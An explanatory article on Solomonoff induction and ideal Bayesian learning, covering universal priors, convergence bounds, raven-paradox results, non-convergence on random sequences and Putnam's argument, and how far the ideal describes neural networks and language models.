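# Solomonoff induction, ideal Bayesian learners and neural networks: how well the ideal describes real learning

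## What are Solomonoff induction and an ideal Bayesian learner, and what would it mean for them to model a real one?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. An idealised reasoner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of its data, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights by the laws of probability as data come in. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory (the study of how short a description of something can get), developed the idea from 1960 on. An ideal Bayesian learner is any reasoner that assigns weights to its hypotheses before seeing data, changes them only by exact use of Bayes' rule, and has no limit on computation. Solomonoff's reasoner is an ideal Bayesian learner that takes all programs as its hypotheses.

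Nobody can build Solomonoff's reasoner, but researchers still consider it a possible account of real systems, especially the neural networks behind today's language models. They disagree about whether it is a good account, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they mean different things by "model".

### Bayesian updating with two coins

Take a bag of a hundred coins, ninety-nine of them fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it again and again, and calls out the results. A learner who hears only the calls has two hypotheses. Its *prior* is the weight it puts on each before the first flip: 0.99 on the fair coin and 0.01 on the two-headed one. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the results so far if that hypothesis is true. After seven heads in a row, that is 1 for the two-headed coin and $(1/2)^7 = 1/128$ for the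 fair coin. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and then divides by the total, so that the weights again sum to one:

$$P(H \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(x \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

The result is the *posterior*. Here the two products are 0.01 for the two-headed coin and about 0.0077 for the fair one, so the two-headed coin's posterior is about 0.56. After ten heads it is 0.91. A single tail makes it zero, and no later run of heads can raise it again because the rule only multiplies.

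The learner can predict the next flip without deciding which coin is being flipped. It averages the two coins' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and this average is called the *posterior predictive*. After seven heads, the probability of another head is $0.564 \times 1 + 0.436 \times 0.5$, or about 0.78. Dividing the probability the learner gave to eight heads in a row before any flips (about 0.0139) by the probability it gave to seven (about 0.0177) produces the same result. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give this ratio as the general form of a prediction: the probability of the data with the new symbol added, divided by the probability of the data alone. Solomonoff induction uses the same ratio.

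Rathmanner and Hutter have to assume that the true hypothesis is on the learner's list. Suppose instead that the coin drawn from the bag is bent and lands heads 70% of the time. The first tail eliminates the two-headed coin, all the weight goes to the fair one, and the learner gives heads a probability of 0.5 from then on, whatever the later flips show. A longer list would help, but someone has to choose the hypotheses and their weights. On what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes as the establishment view among Bayesians, rationality does not determine that choice. The prior expresses the learner's assumptions, and nobody can justify those absolutely. Solomonoff proposed a single prior meant to serve for everything.

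### Solomonoff's prior

Start by writing the observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s, and call the sequence so far $x$.

We also need a machine that can generate such sequences. The usual choice is a *monotone* machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right and can never erase a bit of output. It has as much scratch space as it needs. A *universal machine* is one that can run any program. Its input starts with a coded description of another machine, and it then does whatever that machine would do with the rest of the input. The code has to show where the description ends, which it can do by starting with its own length. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives one such code. A program is a finite string of input bits, and each program counts as a hypothesis about where $x$ came from.

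For the weights, imagine feeding the universal machine coin flips in place of anything purposeful. Each extra bit halves the chance that the flips spell out one particular program, so a program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Ten bits get 1 in 1,024, and twenty bits get about one in a million. That is where the preference for short programs comes from. Nobody has to decree separately that simple explanations are better. (Sterkenburg is less impressed by this. Other starting distributions than fair coin flips lead to the same class of priors, and for those the reading in terms of length no longer holds so neatly.)

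Now add up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, and the asterisk means that the output starts with $x$ and may go on in any way. The sum takes in only minimal programs, those that yield $x$ with their last bit in place and not without it, since otherwise every program would count again with each useless bit tacked on to its end. So $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine running on coin flips will produce something that begins with $x$. The prediction that the next bit is $b$ is the ratio from the coin example:

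$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose $x$ is 010101 and only two programs produce it. An eight-bit program prints 01 over and over, and an eleven-bit program prints 010101 followed by 1s forever. Then $M(x)$ is $2^{-8} + 2^{-11}$. Only the eight-bit program prints a 0 next, so the probability of a 0 is $2^{-8}/(2^{-8} + 2^{-11})$, which is 8/9. If a 0 does follow, the longer program is ruled out. This is Bayes' rule with every likelihood equal to one or zero, because a program's output either agrees with the data or conflicts with them.

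Programs of this kind can still represent a fair coin, because their input can be random. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, compares a machine that prints 0s whatever its input with a machine that copies its input to its output. Given coin flips as input, the first produces $n$ zeros with probability 1 and the second with probability $2^{-n}$. If 0 stands for heads, the first machine behaves like the two-headed coin and the second like the fair one. A universal machine can imitate both, and the number of bits it takes to describe each one determines the prior odds. Odds of 99 to 1 against a machine correspond to a description between six and seven bits longer than the other's. Each head then doubles the odds of the two-headed coin against the fair one, as it did with the bag. Sterkenburg sets out the general theorem that the priors that come from universal machines fed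 with coin flips are exactly the weighted averages over all the probability rules that monotone machines can generate. Solomonoff induction is therefore ideal Bayesian prediction in the ordinary sense, with a very long list of hypotheses.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the chosen machine. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a small $K$. A million coin flips almost certainly have a $K$ close to a million, since no program much shorter than a copy of the flips will reproduce them. The shortest program for $x$ contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to $M(x)$, so $M(x) \geq 2^{-K(x)}$, as Hutter observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The two sides can differ because many longer programs may also print $x$ and together supply much of its probability. The theory's main guarantee is a limit on the ideal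 learner's total prediction error, and that limit depends on the complexity of the process that generates the data.

No program can compute $M$, but one can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-\ell}$ to a running total whenever the output of a program of length $\ell$ reaches $x$. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. At no stage can anyone know how much is still missing, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print $x$, or may run forever without doing so. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can rise or fall while both totals grow. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* also notes that $M(x0) + M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then never print another bit. This makes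 $M$ a "semimeasure" rather than a true probability distribution, though one can rescale it if the missing probability matters.

$M$ also depends on the choice of universal machine. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so the lengths of their shortest programs for any object differ by at most a constant, which is set by the length of the simulating programs. This constant does not grow with the data, but the theory does not limit its size, so an object with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another.

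### From 1964 to deep learning

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed four models of prediction, one of which was equivalent to Bayesian updating with prior probabilities that depend on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. He acknowledged that he had few rigorous results. According to Sterkenburg, Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave the framework a rigorous basis around 1970. Kolmogorov complexity is named after Kolmogorov because he also arrived at it, independently of Solomonoff. Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* describes it as a by-product of Solomonoff's work on induction. Marcus Hutter later extended the theory from predictors to agents. His AIXI agent, which is also uncomputable, uses a universal prior to predict the results of each available course of action and takes the one with the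 highest expected reward.

In a 2009 entry in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff claimed that the uncomputability of his induction method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

Solomonoff induction was long a specialist subject, but deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has revived interest in it. Sterkenburg connects the revival with a puzzle about why such networks do so well on data they were not trained on, which classical learning theory seems unable to explain. A built-in preference for simple functions would partly explain it, and Solomonoff's prior is a formal version of that preference. The resemblance is closer for language models, because their basic training task is to predict the next symbol in a sequence, which is the problem Solomonoff addressed. Young mentions recent work that treats large language models as approximations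 of Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models Are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects that view. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison with Solomonoff induction adds much to the observation that networks favour some kinds of function over others.

### Neural networks, and the two places where they learn

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights* (unrelated to the weights that a Bayesian puts on hypotheses). The input is a list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple fixed function to each sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The last layer gives the output. The weights start out random, so the output is useless until training improves it by *gradient descent*. This procedure measures the error on some examples, computes whether a small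 increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Most current language models are a kind of neural network called a *transformer*. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its "attention" layers let the calculation at each position use information from earlier positions, giving more weight to some than others depending on their content. It outputs a probability for every possible next token. The usual measure of error is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token.

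Such a network learns during training, while gradient descent changes its weights. It also learns in context, after training has ended and the weights are fixed. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations and then gives one more English word, a language model assigns the right French word a higher probability than it would without the list. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes these as an outer process that adjusts the network's parameters across many tasks and an inner process that adapts to the current task through the network's memory of what it has read.

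The inner process has a precise link to Bayes' rule. Suppose that each training sequence comes about in two steps: first a draw of a task $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, then a draw of the sequence itself from that task. Li and Teng recall the known result that the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is then

$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{<t})\,\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far and $w_\nu(x_{<t})$ is the posterior of task $\nu$ given those tokens. This is the posterior predictive. Train a network on sequences of flips from coins out of the bag, and a network with the lowest possible loss has to answer 0.78 after seven heads, with its weights frozen, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Make the tasks all computable processes, with a universal prior over them, and the best predictor is Solomonoff induction itself. The result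 concerns the best possible predictor, of course. A network of limited size at the end of an imperfect training run is some other predictor, near the best one or not so near.

Solomonoff induction corresponds less closely to training. Young says it "cannot be trained" because it predicts the continuation of a single sequence, with no earlier stage for learning from a dataset. One could join the whole dataset together and use it as the start of the sequence. Young objects that the order of the pieces might then carry information that the pieces themselves lack, for example if they were in alphabetical order, and that the reasoner might settle on programs more complicated than the dataset's real source. He instead proposes putting a prior over universal machines and updating it on the dataset before making predictions. This update corresponds to training, and he proves that the method yields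 the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. The proof does not establish whether gradient descent behaves at all like this update.

A network's prior depends on whether it is learning in context or in training. In context, the prior is the mixture of tasks in the training data. During training, it is whatever the network's design and random starting weights favour before any data arrive. A network could be close to the ideal in one kind of learning and far from it in the other.

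### What "a good model" could mean

In the strongest sense, the ideal models a learner if it describes what the learner computes. A neural network would then contain parts that represent hypotheses and quantities that act as their posteriors, and it would update those quantities by Bayes' rule or something close to it. Correct predictions alone cannot establish this. Take a coin of unknown bias and a prior that treats all biases as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal Bayesian learner's probability for another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. A device that just counts heads and flips and computes this fraction will always make the same predictions, yet it contains no hypotheses. To tell the two apart, one has to examine their internal computations or find conditions under which those computations would give different answers.

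A weaker claim is that the ideal predicts the learner's behaviour, which is entirely true of the two-counter device. This claim is the easiest to test, provided that the prior is settled beforehand. With the bag of coins the prior is known, so we can calculate the error of a network that predicts 0.6 after seven heads. Nobody can write down the prior for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so it is tempting to pick one afterwards that fits. Sterkenburg points out that for any prediction method that really runs, one can find a universal machine and limits on computation that make the method an approximation of Solomonoff induction. He is arguing against the view that machine learning research is progressing towards the ideal, but his point also applies to a single network. Unless the universal machine is fixed in advance, the claim that a network approximates Solomonoff induction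 is compatible with any behaviour.

The ideal can also serve as a standard by which to judge the learner. In 1997 Solomonoff called it "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" (quoted by Sterkenburg). When the ideal is used this way, a network's departure from it counts against the network, though the same departure would still be evidence against the ideal as a description. Experiments can show how far networks fall short of the ideal, but showing that it is the right standard takes an argument about what good reasoning is for a learner with limited time and memory. In a comment on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a defence of the ideal by the AI risk writer Yudkowsky, gjm objected that the method needs infinite computation, so no possible technology could carry it out. In gjm's view, that makes it less credible as the one true way to draw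 inferences. The commenter would still accept that, other things being equal, one should prefer whichever of two explanations of the same observations corresponds to the shorter program, if one can tell which that is.

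## What do the ideal learner's beliefs look like as evidence comes in?

Suppose that an ideal learner has only four programs to consider. The shortest, at 2 bits, prints 0s forever. A 3-bit program repeats 01, a 4-bit program repeats 001, and a 6-bit program prints four 0s and then 1s forever. Solomonoff's weights for them are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64, or 16, 8, 4 and 1 sixty-fourths. Dividing each by the total of 29 gives the learner's starting probabilities. If every bit that arrives is a 0, they change like this:

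| Program | Length | Start | After 0 | After 00 | After 000 | After 0000 | After 00000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 01 repeated | 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 repeated | 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| four 0s, then 1s | 6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first 0 changes nothing, because all four programs print it. The second 0 rules out "01 repeated" and leaves "always 0" with probability 16/21, "001 repeated" with 4/21 and the remaining program with 1/21. If the third bit is 1, the probability of "001 repeated" rises from 4/21 to 1, because no other remaining program prints a 1 there. If the third bit is 0, "001 repeated" is ruled out and the probability of "always 0" rises to 16/17. The fourth bit doesn't change this, because both remaining programs print a 0. If the fifth bit is 1, the program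 that was least probable at the start becomes certain.

In this example, a program that matches the data keeps the weight it started with. Its share of the total grows only because other programs are ruled out and the total shrinks. Two programs that have both matched the data so far therefore stand in the same ratio as before any data. "Always 0" starts out sixteen times as probable as "four 0s, then 1s", and it is still sixteen times as probable after four 0s. The run of 0s is not evidence against the program that is about to switch, because both programs print it equally well. That program is less probable only because it is longer, and the learner accounts for length once, when it sets the starting weights.

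Beliefs can also change smoothly, as they did with the bag of coins. In Solomonoff's sum, this smooth change consists of many small removals. Each new bit removes half of the remaining programs that represent the fair coin.

The sum includes all programs, so for every position it includes one that prints 0s up to that point and then a 1. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) show in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that a learner that has seen only 0s gives a 1 at position $n$ a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, where $K(n)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number $n$. This probability falls unevenly, rising again at positions that are easy to describe, however long the run of 0s has been. For example, $2^{1000}$ has a very short description, while most numbers of about that size need roughly a thousand bits, so the learner gives a 1 a much higher probability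 at position $2^{1000}$ than at most positions around it.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor nevertheless learns. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the data, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next bit, and suppose that a program can compute it. At every step, take the difference between the probability that $M$ gives to a 1 and the probability that $\mu$ gives to it, and square it. Add up these squares over the whole infinite sequence, and average the total over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. Then

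$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, explains the bound in these terms, with the complexity standing in for the exact prior weight of the source, from which it may differ by a constant.

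The proof starts from the fact that $M$ is a weighted average that includes $\mu$ with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every $x$. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits. Sterkenburg gives the general form of this bound for Bayesian mixtures, and it holds on every sequence, whether or not $\mu$ produced it. When the data do come from $\mu$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected squared error at each step is at most half the expected excess loss, measured in nats (one bit is $\ln 2$ nats). Summing over all steps gives the theorem.

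For a source of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. An error of 0.5 in the probability adds 0.25 to the sum, so the learner can expect to make errors that large on at most 1,386 of its infinitely many predictions. For errors of 0.1 or more, the expected number is at most about 34,700. Since the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. The learner is also unlikely to do much worse than average. Hutter and Muchnik prove this with a different measure of error, the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 2. For the same source, the expected number of predictions with a distance of 0.1 or more is at most 6,931, and the chance of 7,131 or more is below 1 in 20,000.

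The theorem limits the total squared error but not when the errors occur. If the true source in the four-program example is "four 0s, then 1s", its length of 6 bits limits the total to about 2.08. The learner's errors are 0.28 on the second bit, 0.19 on the third and 0.94 on the fifth, and their squares add up to about 1.0, of which 0.89 comes from the fifth bit. If the switch instead comes after a million 0s, the program need not be much longer, because a million has a short description, so the limit hardly rises. But the learner will then make its one large error a million bits in, after a long run of nearly perfect predictions. Accurate predictions so far therefore don't guarantee that the large errors are over, and nobody can calculate from the data how much more error the limit allows, because $\mu$ is unknown and $K(\mu)$ is uncomputable.

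### When a black raven counts against "all ravens are black"

The theorem concerns the next observation, but a learner also has beliefs about the whole future, such as the belief that two 1s will never come in a row. In the four-program example, only "four 0s, then 1s" breaks this rule, so the learner's initial belief in the rule is 28/29, or 0.966. The belief falls to 20/21 (0.952) after the second 0 and 16/17 (0.941) after the third, even though 0s fit the rule, because each of those two 0s eliminates a program that obeys the rule and leaves the one that breaks it. The belief rises to 1 only after the fifth 0, which eliminates the program that breaks the rule.

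Philosophers know this kind of case from the debate about *Nicod's criterion*, the principle that observing an F that is a G supports the hypothesis that all Fs are Gs. A black raven should then support "all ravens are black". But this hypothesis is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", which a green apple supports by the same criterion. Carl Hempel made this paradox famous in the 1940s. The usual Bayesian response accepts that the apple supports the hypothesis, but only very slightly, because there are far more non-black things than ravens.

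A Bayesian learner can come to believe that all ravens are black only if its prior gives that hypothesis a probability above zero. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) examines the classical prior that treats every possible share of black ravens as equally likely. A share of exactly 100% is one point on a continuous scale, so its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. As a learner with this prior sees more black ravens, it becomes surer that the next one will be black but still gives zero probability to the claim that all of them are. Solomonoff's prior gives that claim positive weight because some program prints nothing but black ravens.

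*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how a Solomonoff learner's belief that all ravens are black changes with evidence. The learner sees a sequence of four possible symbols, for black ravens, non-black ravens, black things that are not ravens and non-black things that are not ravens. Its belief that all ravens are black is the share of weight on programs that never print a non-black raven. If the data come from a computable source that never produces a non-black raven, this belief tends to 1 with probability 1. But the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, because a short program can print a non-black raven at a remote but easily described time, and the data cannot rule it out before then. The learner can therefore take extremely long to become confident of a general law even when there is a tight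 limit on its total error in predicting the next symbol.

The belief does not rise steadily, either. In one example, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine whose prior puts half its weight on an endless run of non-black non-ravens, a quarter on an endless run of black ravens, and almost a quarter on one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The small remainder goes to an ordinary universal prior, so that no program is left out. The learner's belief that all ravens are black starts at 75% or more. If the first observation is a black raven, it rules out the non-raven hypothesis, which contributed most to that belief, and the other two hypotheses have almost equal weight. When the remainder is very small, the belief falls to about 50%.

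One could blame the peculiar machine for this, so the theorems cover all of them. Sort the programs that fit the history before the new observation by whether they would ever print a non-black raven and whether they survive. Let $A$ be the weight of law-abiding programs that the new symbol refutes, $B$ that of law-breaking programs that it refutes, and $C$ and $D$ the weights of the law-abiding and law-breaking programs that survive. Let $E$ be the weight of programs that print the history so far and then nothing more. These count as law-abiding, since they never print a non-black raven, but any new symbol refutes them. The belief falls exactly when

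$$AD + DE > BC$$

For the second 0 in the four-program example, these weights are 8, 0, 20, 1 and 0, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 0.

With $M$ as Solomonoff defined it, Leike and Hutter prove that the belief that all ravens are black falls infinitely often on every computable sequence without a non-black raven, including the sequence of only black ravens. This happens because some programs stop printing. A law-breaking program refuted at time $t$ must match the data until $t$ and then differ, so it has to contain a description of $t$, which is long for most times. A program that stops printing at time $t$ can be much shorter. It can start from an easily described time and, before printing each further symbol, search for a short description of the current time. When it reaches a time with no short description, the search never ends. At such times $E$ is large compared with $B$,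 and the next black raven lowers the belief.

Normalising $M$ changes the result. The normalised version, which Leike and Hutter take from Solomonoff, rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols at each step so that they add up to one. It gives no probability to the sequence ending, so $E$ is zero. On any computable sequence without a non-black raven, the belief can then fall only finitely many times, and after some point it rises with every observation. The normalised learner can still break Nicod's criterion. After a long, regular sequence of green apples, a black raven can lower its belief that all ravens are black. The black raven rules out the programs that made the learner nearly certain of another green apple. Among the programs that allowed for a black raven, those that later print a non-black raven are not much longer than the others. Inserting black ravens at well-chosen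 times can make the belief fall infinitely often, though the resulting sequence is not computable. For random data the question is open. If each observation is an independent draw from the three permitted symbols, $AD$, $DE$ and $BC$ all shrink at the same rate, and whether the belief rises or falls depends on the machine and on luck.

Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's criterion, not the ideal. They borrow an argument from the statistician I. J. Good, which compares two worlds. One has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and the other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so drawing one is good evidence for the world with the white raven. Leike repeats this verdict in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of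 Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) goes further, arguing that if arbitrary background knowledge is allowed, one can refute every rule of induction this way, not only Nicod's.

Good's bird example shows that a learner can reasonably lose some belief in a law when the evidence rules out a plausible reason for believing it. This applies to the four-program case and the machine with the peculiar prior, but it is less help with the endless falls in belief under unnormalised $M$. Those happen because the learner counts "the observations will stop here" as a way for all ravens to be black. It seems odd to educate one's intuition to accept these endless falls when a simple rescaling removes them on computable sequences.

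### Regular bits among irregular ones

The convergence theorem requires a computable source for the whole sequence. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which only some bits follow a rule. In its main example, each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, a pattern a child would soon notice, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computable source would produce. The practical motive is classification. In a sequence of images of handwritten characters, each followed by its correct label, the labels may follow a simple rule even if nothing simple or computable governs which images appear.

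The positive result is for normalised $M$. Suppose a rule, computed by a program that always halts, either predicts the next bit from the bits so far or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, then normalised $M$'s probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at the places where the rule predicts. The result doesn't cover the other places. The proof treats the first bit that breaks the rule as the end of a program's output. Programs that break the rule at a given place can therefore be treated like programs that print one finite string and halt, and their total weight becomes negligible next to $M$'s weight on the true sequence. This last step relies on a theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky that was unpublished at the time.

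Without normalisation the result fails. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it, yet $M$'s probability for the copied bit does not tend to 1. They start with a procedure that builds a string using successive approximations to $M$ from below. Whenever one possible next bit acquires a weight above $2^{-n}$, the procedure appends the other bit. It eventually stops, since each step uses up more than $2^{-n}$ of $M$'s limited weight. At that point both continuations have a weight of at most $2^{-n}$. The string itself has a far larger weight, at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, because a program can print it given only $n$. So $M$ gives almost all its probability to the sequence ending there. Joining such strings for larger and larger $n$, and then doubling every bit, produces the sequence.

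The failure is limited, because $M$'s probability for the correct bit never falls below some positive constant. Lattimore and colleagues say that one can still use $M$ to predict the copied bits as one would use the normalised version. They attribute the failure to $M$'s missing probability and do not question the intuition that a good predictor should detect the pattern. Normalising $M$ sacrifices no computability, since one can only approximate the unnormalised predictions too. They were surprised that normalisation mattered, since they knew of no other result about $M$'s predictions that depended on it.

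Unlike the convergence theorem, the positive result sets no limit on the total error. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that a limit proportional to the complexity of the rule may exist, but do not prove it. They also leave open what happens if the rule is probabilistic, as it would be if a few labels in the classification example were wrong.

### Random sequences on which the predictions never settle

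Even with a computable source, the theorem guarantees convergence only with probability 1, so predictions may fail to converge on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero. Under a fair coin, every infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't show whether the exceptions are all atypical, such as endless heads, or include some that look like ordinary coin flips.

*Martin-Löf randomness* makes "ordinary" precise. A sequence is random relative to a source $\mu$ if it passes every effective statistical test for having come from $\mu$, such as having the right long-run frequency of heads. An equivalent definition, using Solomonoff's prior, requires a constant $c$ such that $M(x) \le c\,\mu(x)$ for every initial stretch $x$ of the sequence, so the universal learner never assigns the data more than $c$ times the probability that the true source does. Textbooks stated that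 $M$'s predictions converge on all such sequences. Hutter (2003) asked whether this was true in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, and Hutter and Muchnik report that the published proof contained an error.

Hutter and Muchnik also show that the claim is false for at least one universal $M$, with a fair coin as the source. Their sequence takes a 0 whenever $M$'s weight on the resulting string is no greater than the coin's, and otherwise takes a 1. $M$'s weight therefore never exceeds the coin's along the sequence, which makes the sequence random. But a program can approximate the sequence step by step, and Hutter and Muchnik use those approximations to build another universal $M$ whose predictions on it stray from 1/2 again and again. Lattimore and Hutter later proved, in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, that every universal mixture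 fails on some random sequence, whichever machine is used. Hutter and Muchnik did find a non-universal mixture, over a narrower class of hypotheses, that converges on every random sequence.

Sterkenburg notes that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, based on different universal machines, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. But on data from a computable source, both predictors' probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, and so to each other.

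In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, a master's thesis in logic, Saarinen (2025) extends the failures from the fair coin to any source where the probability of each bit always stays at least some fixed distance away from 0 and 1, such as the bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Saarinen proves that, for each such source, some universal $M$ fails to converge on some random sequence. The theorem's wording suggests that a single $M$ fails for all these sources, but the proof constructs $M$ from the source, so a different source may need a different $M$. A second theorem extends the failure to every universal mixture, but for a stricter kind of convergence in which the probabilities of both possible next bits must approach the true ones.

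Normalising would affect the two theorems differently. In the constructive proof of the first, $M$ infinitely often gives too high a probability to the bit that comes next. Normalising can only raise that probability further, so it doesn't fix the problem. The proof of the second theorem shows that $M$'s probabilities for 0 and 1 infinitely often add up to less than one, by at least a fixed amount. After normalisation they always add up to one, so the proof no longer works, but this doesn't show that the normalised predictor converges.

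The learner's predictions never settle on these sequences, but its total log loss stays within a constant of the loss of a predictor that knows the true source. The lower limit follows from the randomness of the sequences, and the upper limit follows from the bound behind the convergence theorem. Whatever the learner gains by being overconfident at some steps, it therefore roughly loses at others.

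Saarinen treats these failures as further reason to doubt that the ideal deserves to be called a gold standard. He calls the sequences adversarial because their definition uses $M$'s own predictions to choose each bit, but he also worries that they could turn up in real training data, since they are random with respect to the source and in that sense typical of it. That worry seems misplaced, because the sequences on which $M$ fails have a total probability of zero under that source, so data drawn from it will almost surely avoid them. An opponent who knew $M$ could produce one deliberately, but only by computing something that no program can compute. Saarinen proposes judging a method by its "practical optimality", meaning that it does not do much worse than any other method on a wide range of tasks that people care about. He thinks Solomonoff's predictor might meet this standard if few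 of those tasks are adversarial, but he defines the standard only informally, and checking would require running the predictor, which is incomputable.

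## Can any learner that really runs come close to Solomonoff induction?

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument showing that no program can even match their main guarantee, convergence to the true probabilities for every computable source.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build an inductive logic, a formal system that fixes how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam interpreted this aim as designing a learning machine, which he said should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that nothing can meet both requirements.

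For any computable predictor, there is an infinite computable sequence on which it never gives the next bit a probability above 0.5, however much of the sequence it has already received. Each bit of the sequence is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability given the bits before it, or 0 if there is a tie. The predictor can't give both bits a probability above 0.5, so the chosen bit always gets 0.5 or less. The sequence is computable because generating each bit only requires running the predictor and comparing two probabilities.

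This construction works on the device that, after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, gives another head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. With 1 standing for heads, the probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The probability falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. It then returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 0, and falls to 2/5, so the fourth bit is 1. The sequence that defeats the device is 010101 and so on, an alternating pattern that is easy to predict.

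For a cleverer predictor, the sequence that defeats it is more complicated, but never much more complicated than the predictor itself, since the program for the sequence is the predictor's own program plus a short loop. If the two total 1,000 bits, the Solomonoff learner's total squared error on the sequence is again at most about 347. The computable predictor's squared error is at least 0.25 on every bit, so its total exceeds 347 within 1,400 bits and keeps growing.

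The argument shows that every computable learner fails to predict some patterns, including some computable ones. It doesn't show that such a learner must do badly on the data it is likely to meet. A natural process is unlikely to contain a copy of a sophisticated predictor and contradict its predictions, though an opponent in a game might do exactly this.

Sterkenburg also considers a more modest aim, which doesn't assume that the world is computable. A predictor might count as universal if it did about as well as any predictor people could build. A weighted average over all computable predictors achieves this, because the bound on log loss for Bayesian mixtures holds on every sequence. But Putnam's argument implies that this average is not computable, so people couldn't build it.

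### How Solomonoff's mixture escapes, and how far

Computability theory has a similar problem with a known solution. No program can list exactly the computable functions that return a value for every whole number. If one could, we could define a new function whose value at $n$ is the $n$th function's value at $n$, plus one. The new function would be computable and return a value for every whole number, yet it would differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that are undefined for some inputs. A program can list all programs, and if the $n$th program never halts on input $n$, the new function is also undefined at $n$, so it need not differ from the function that the $n$th program computes.

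Solomonoff's $M$ avoids Putnam's argument in the same way. Its programs may stop printing, and $M$ only has to be computable from below. The class of all such weightings contains universal members, including $M$.

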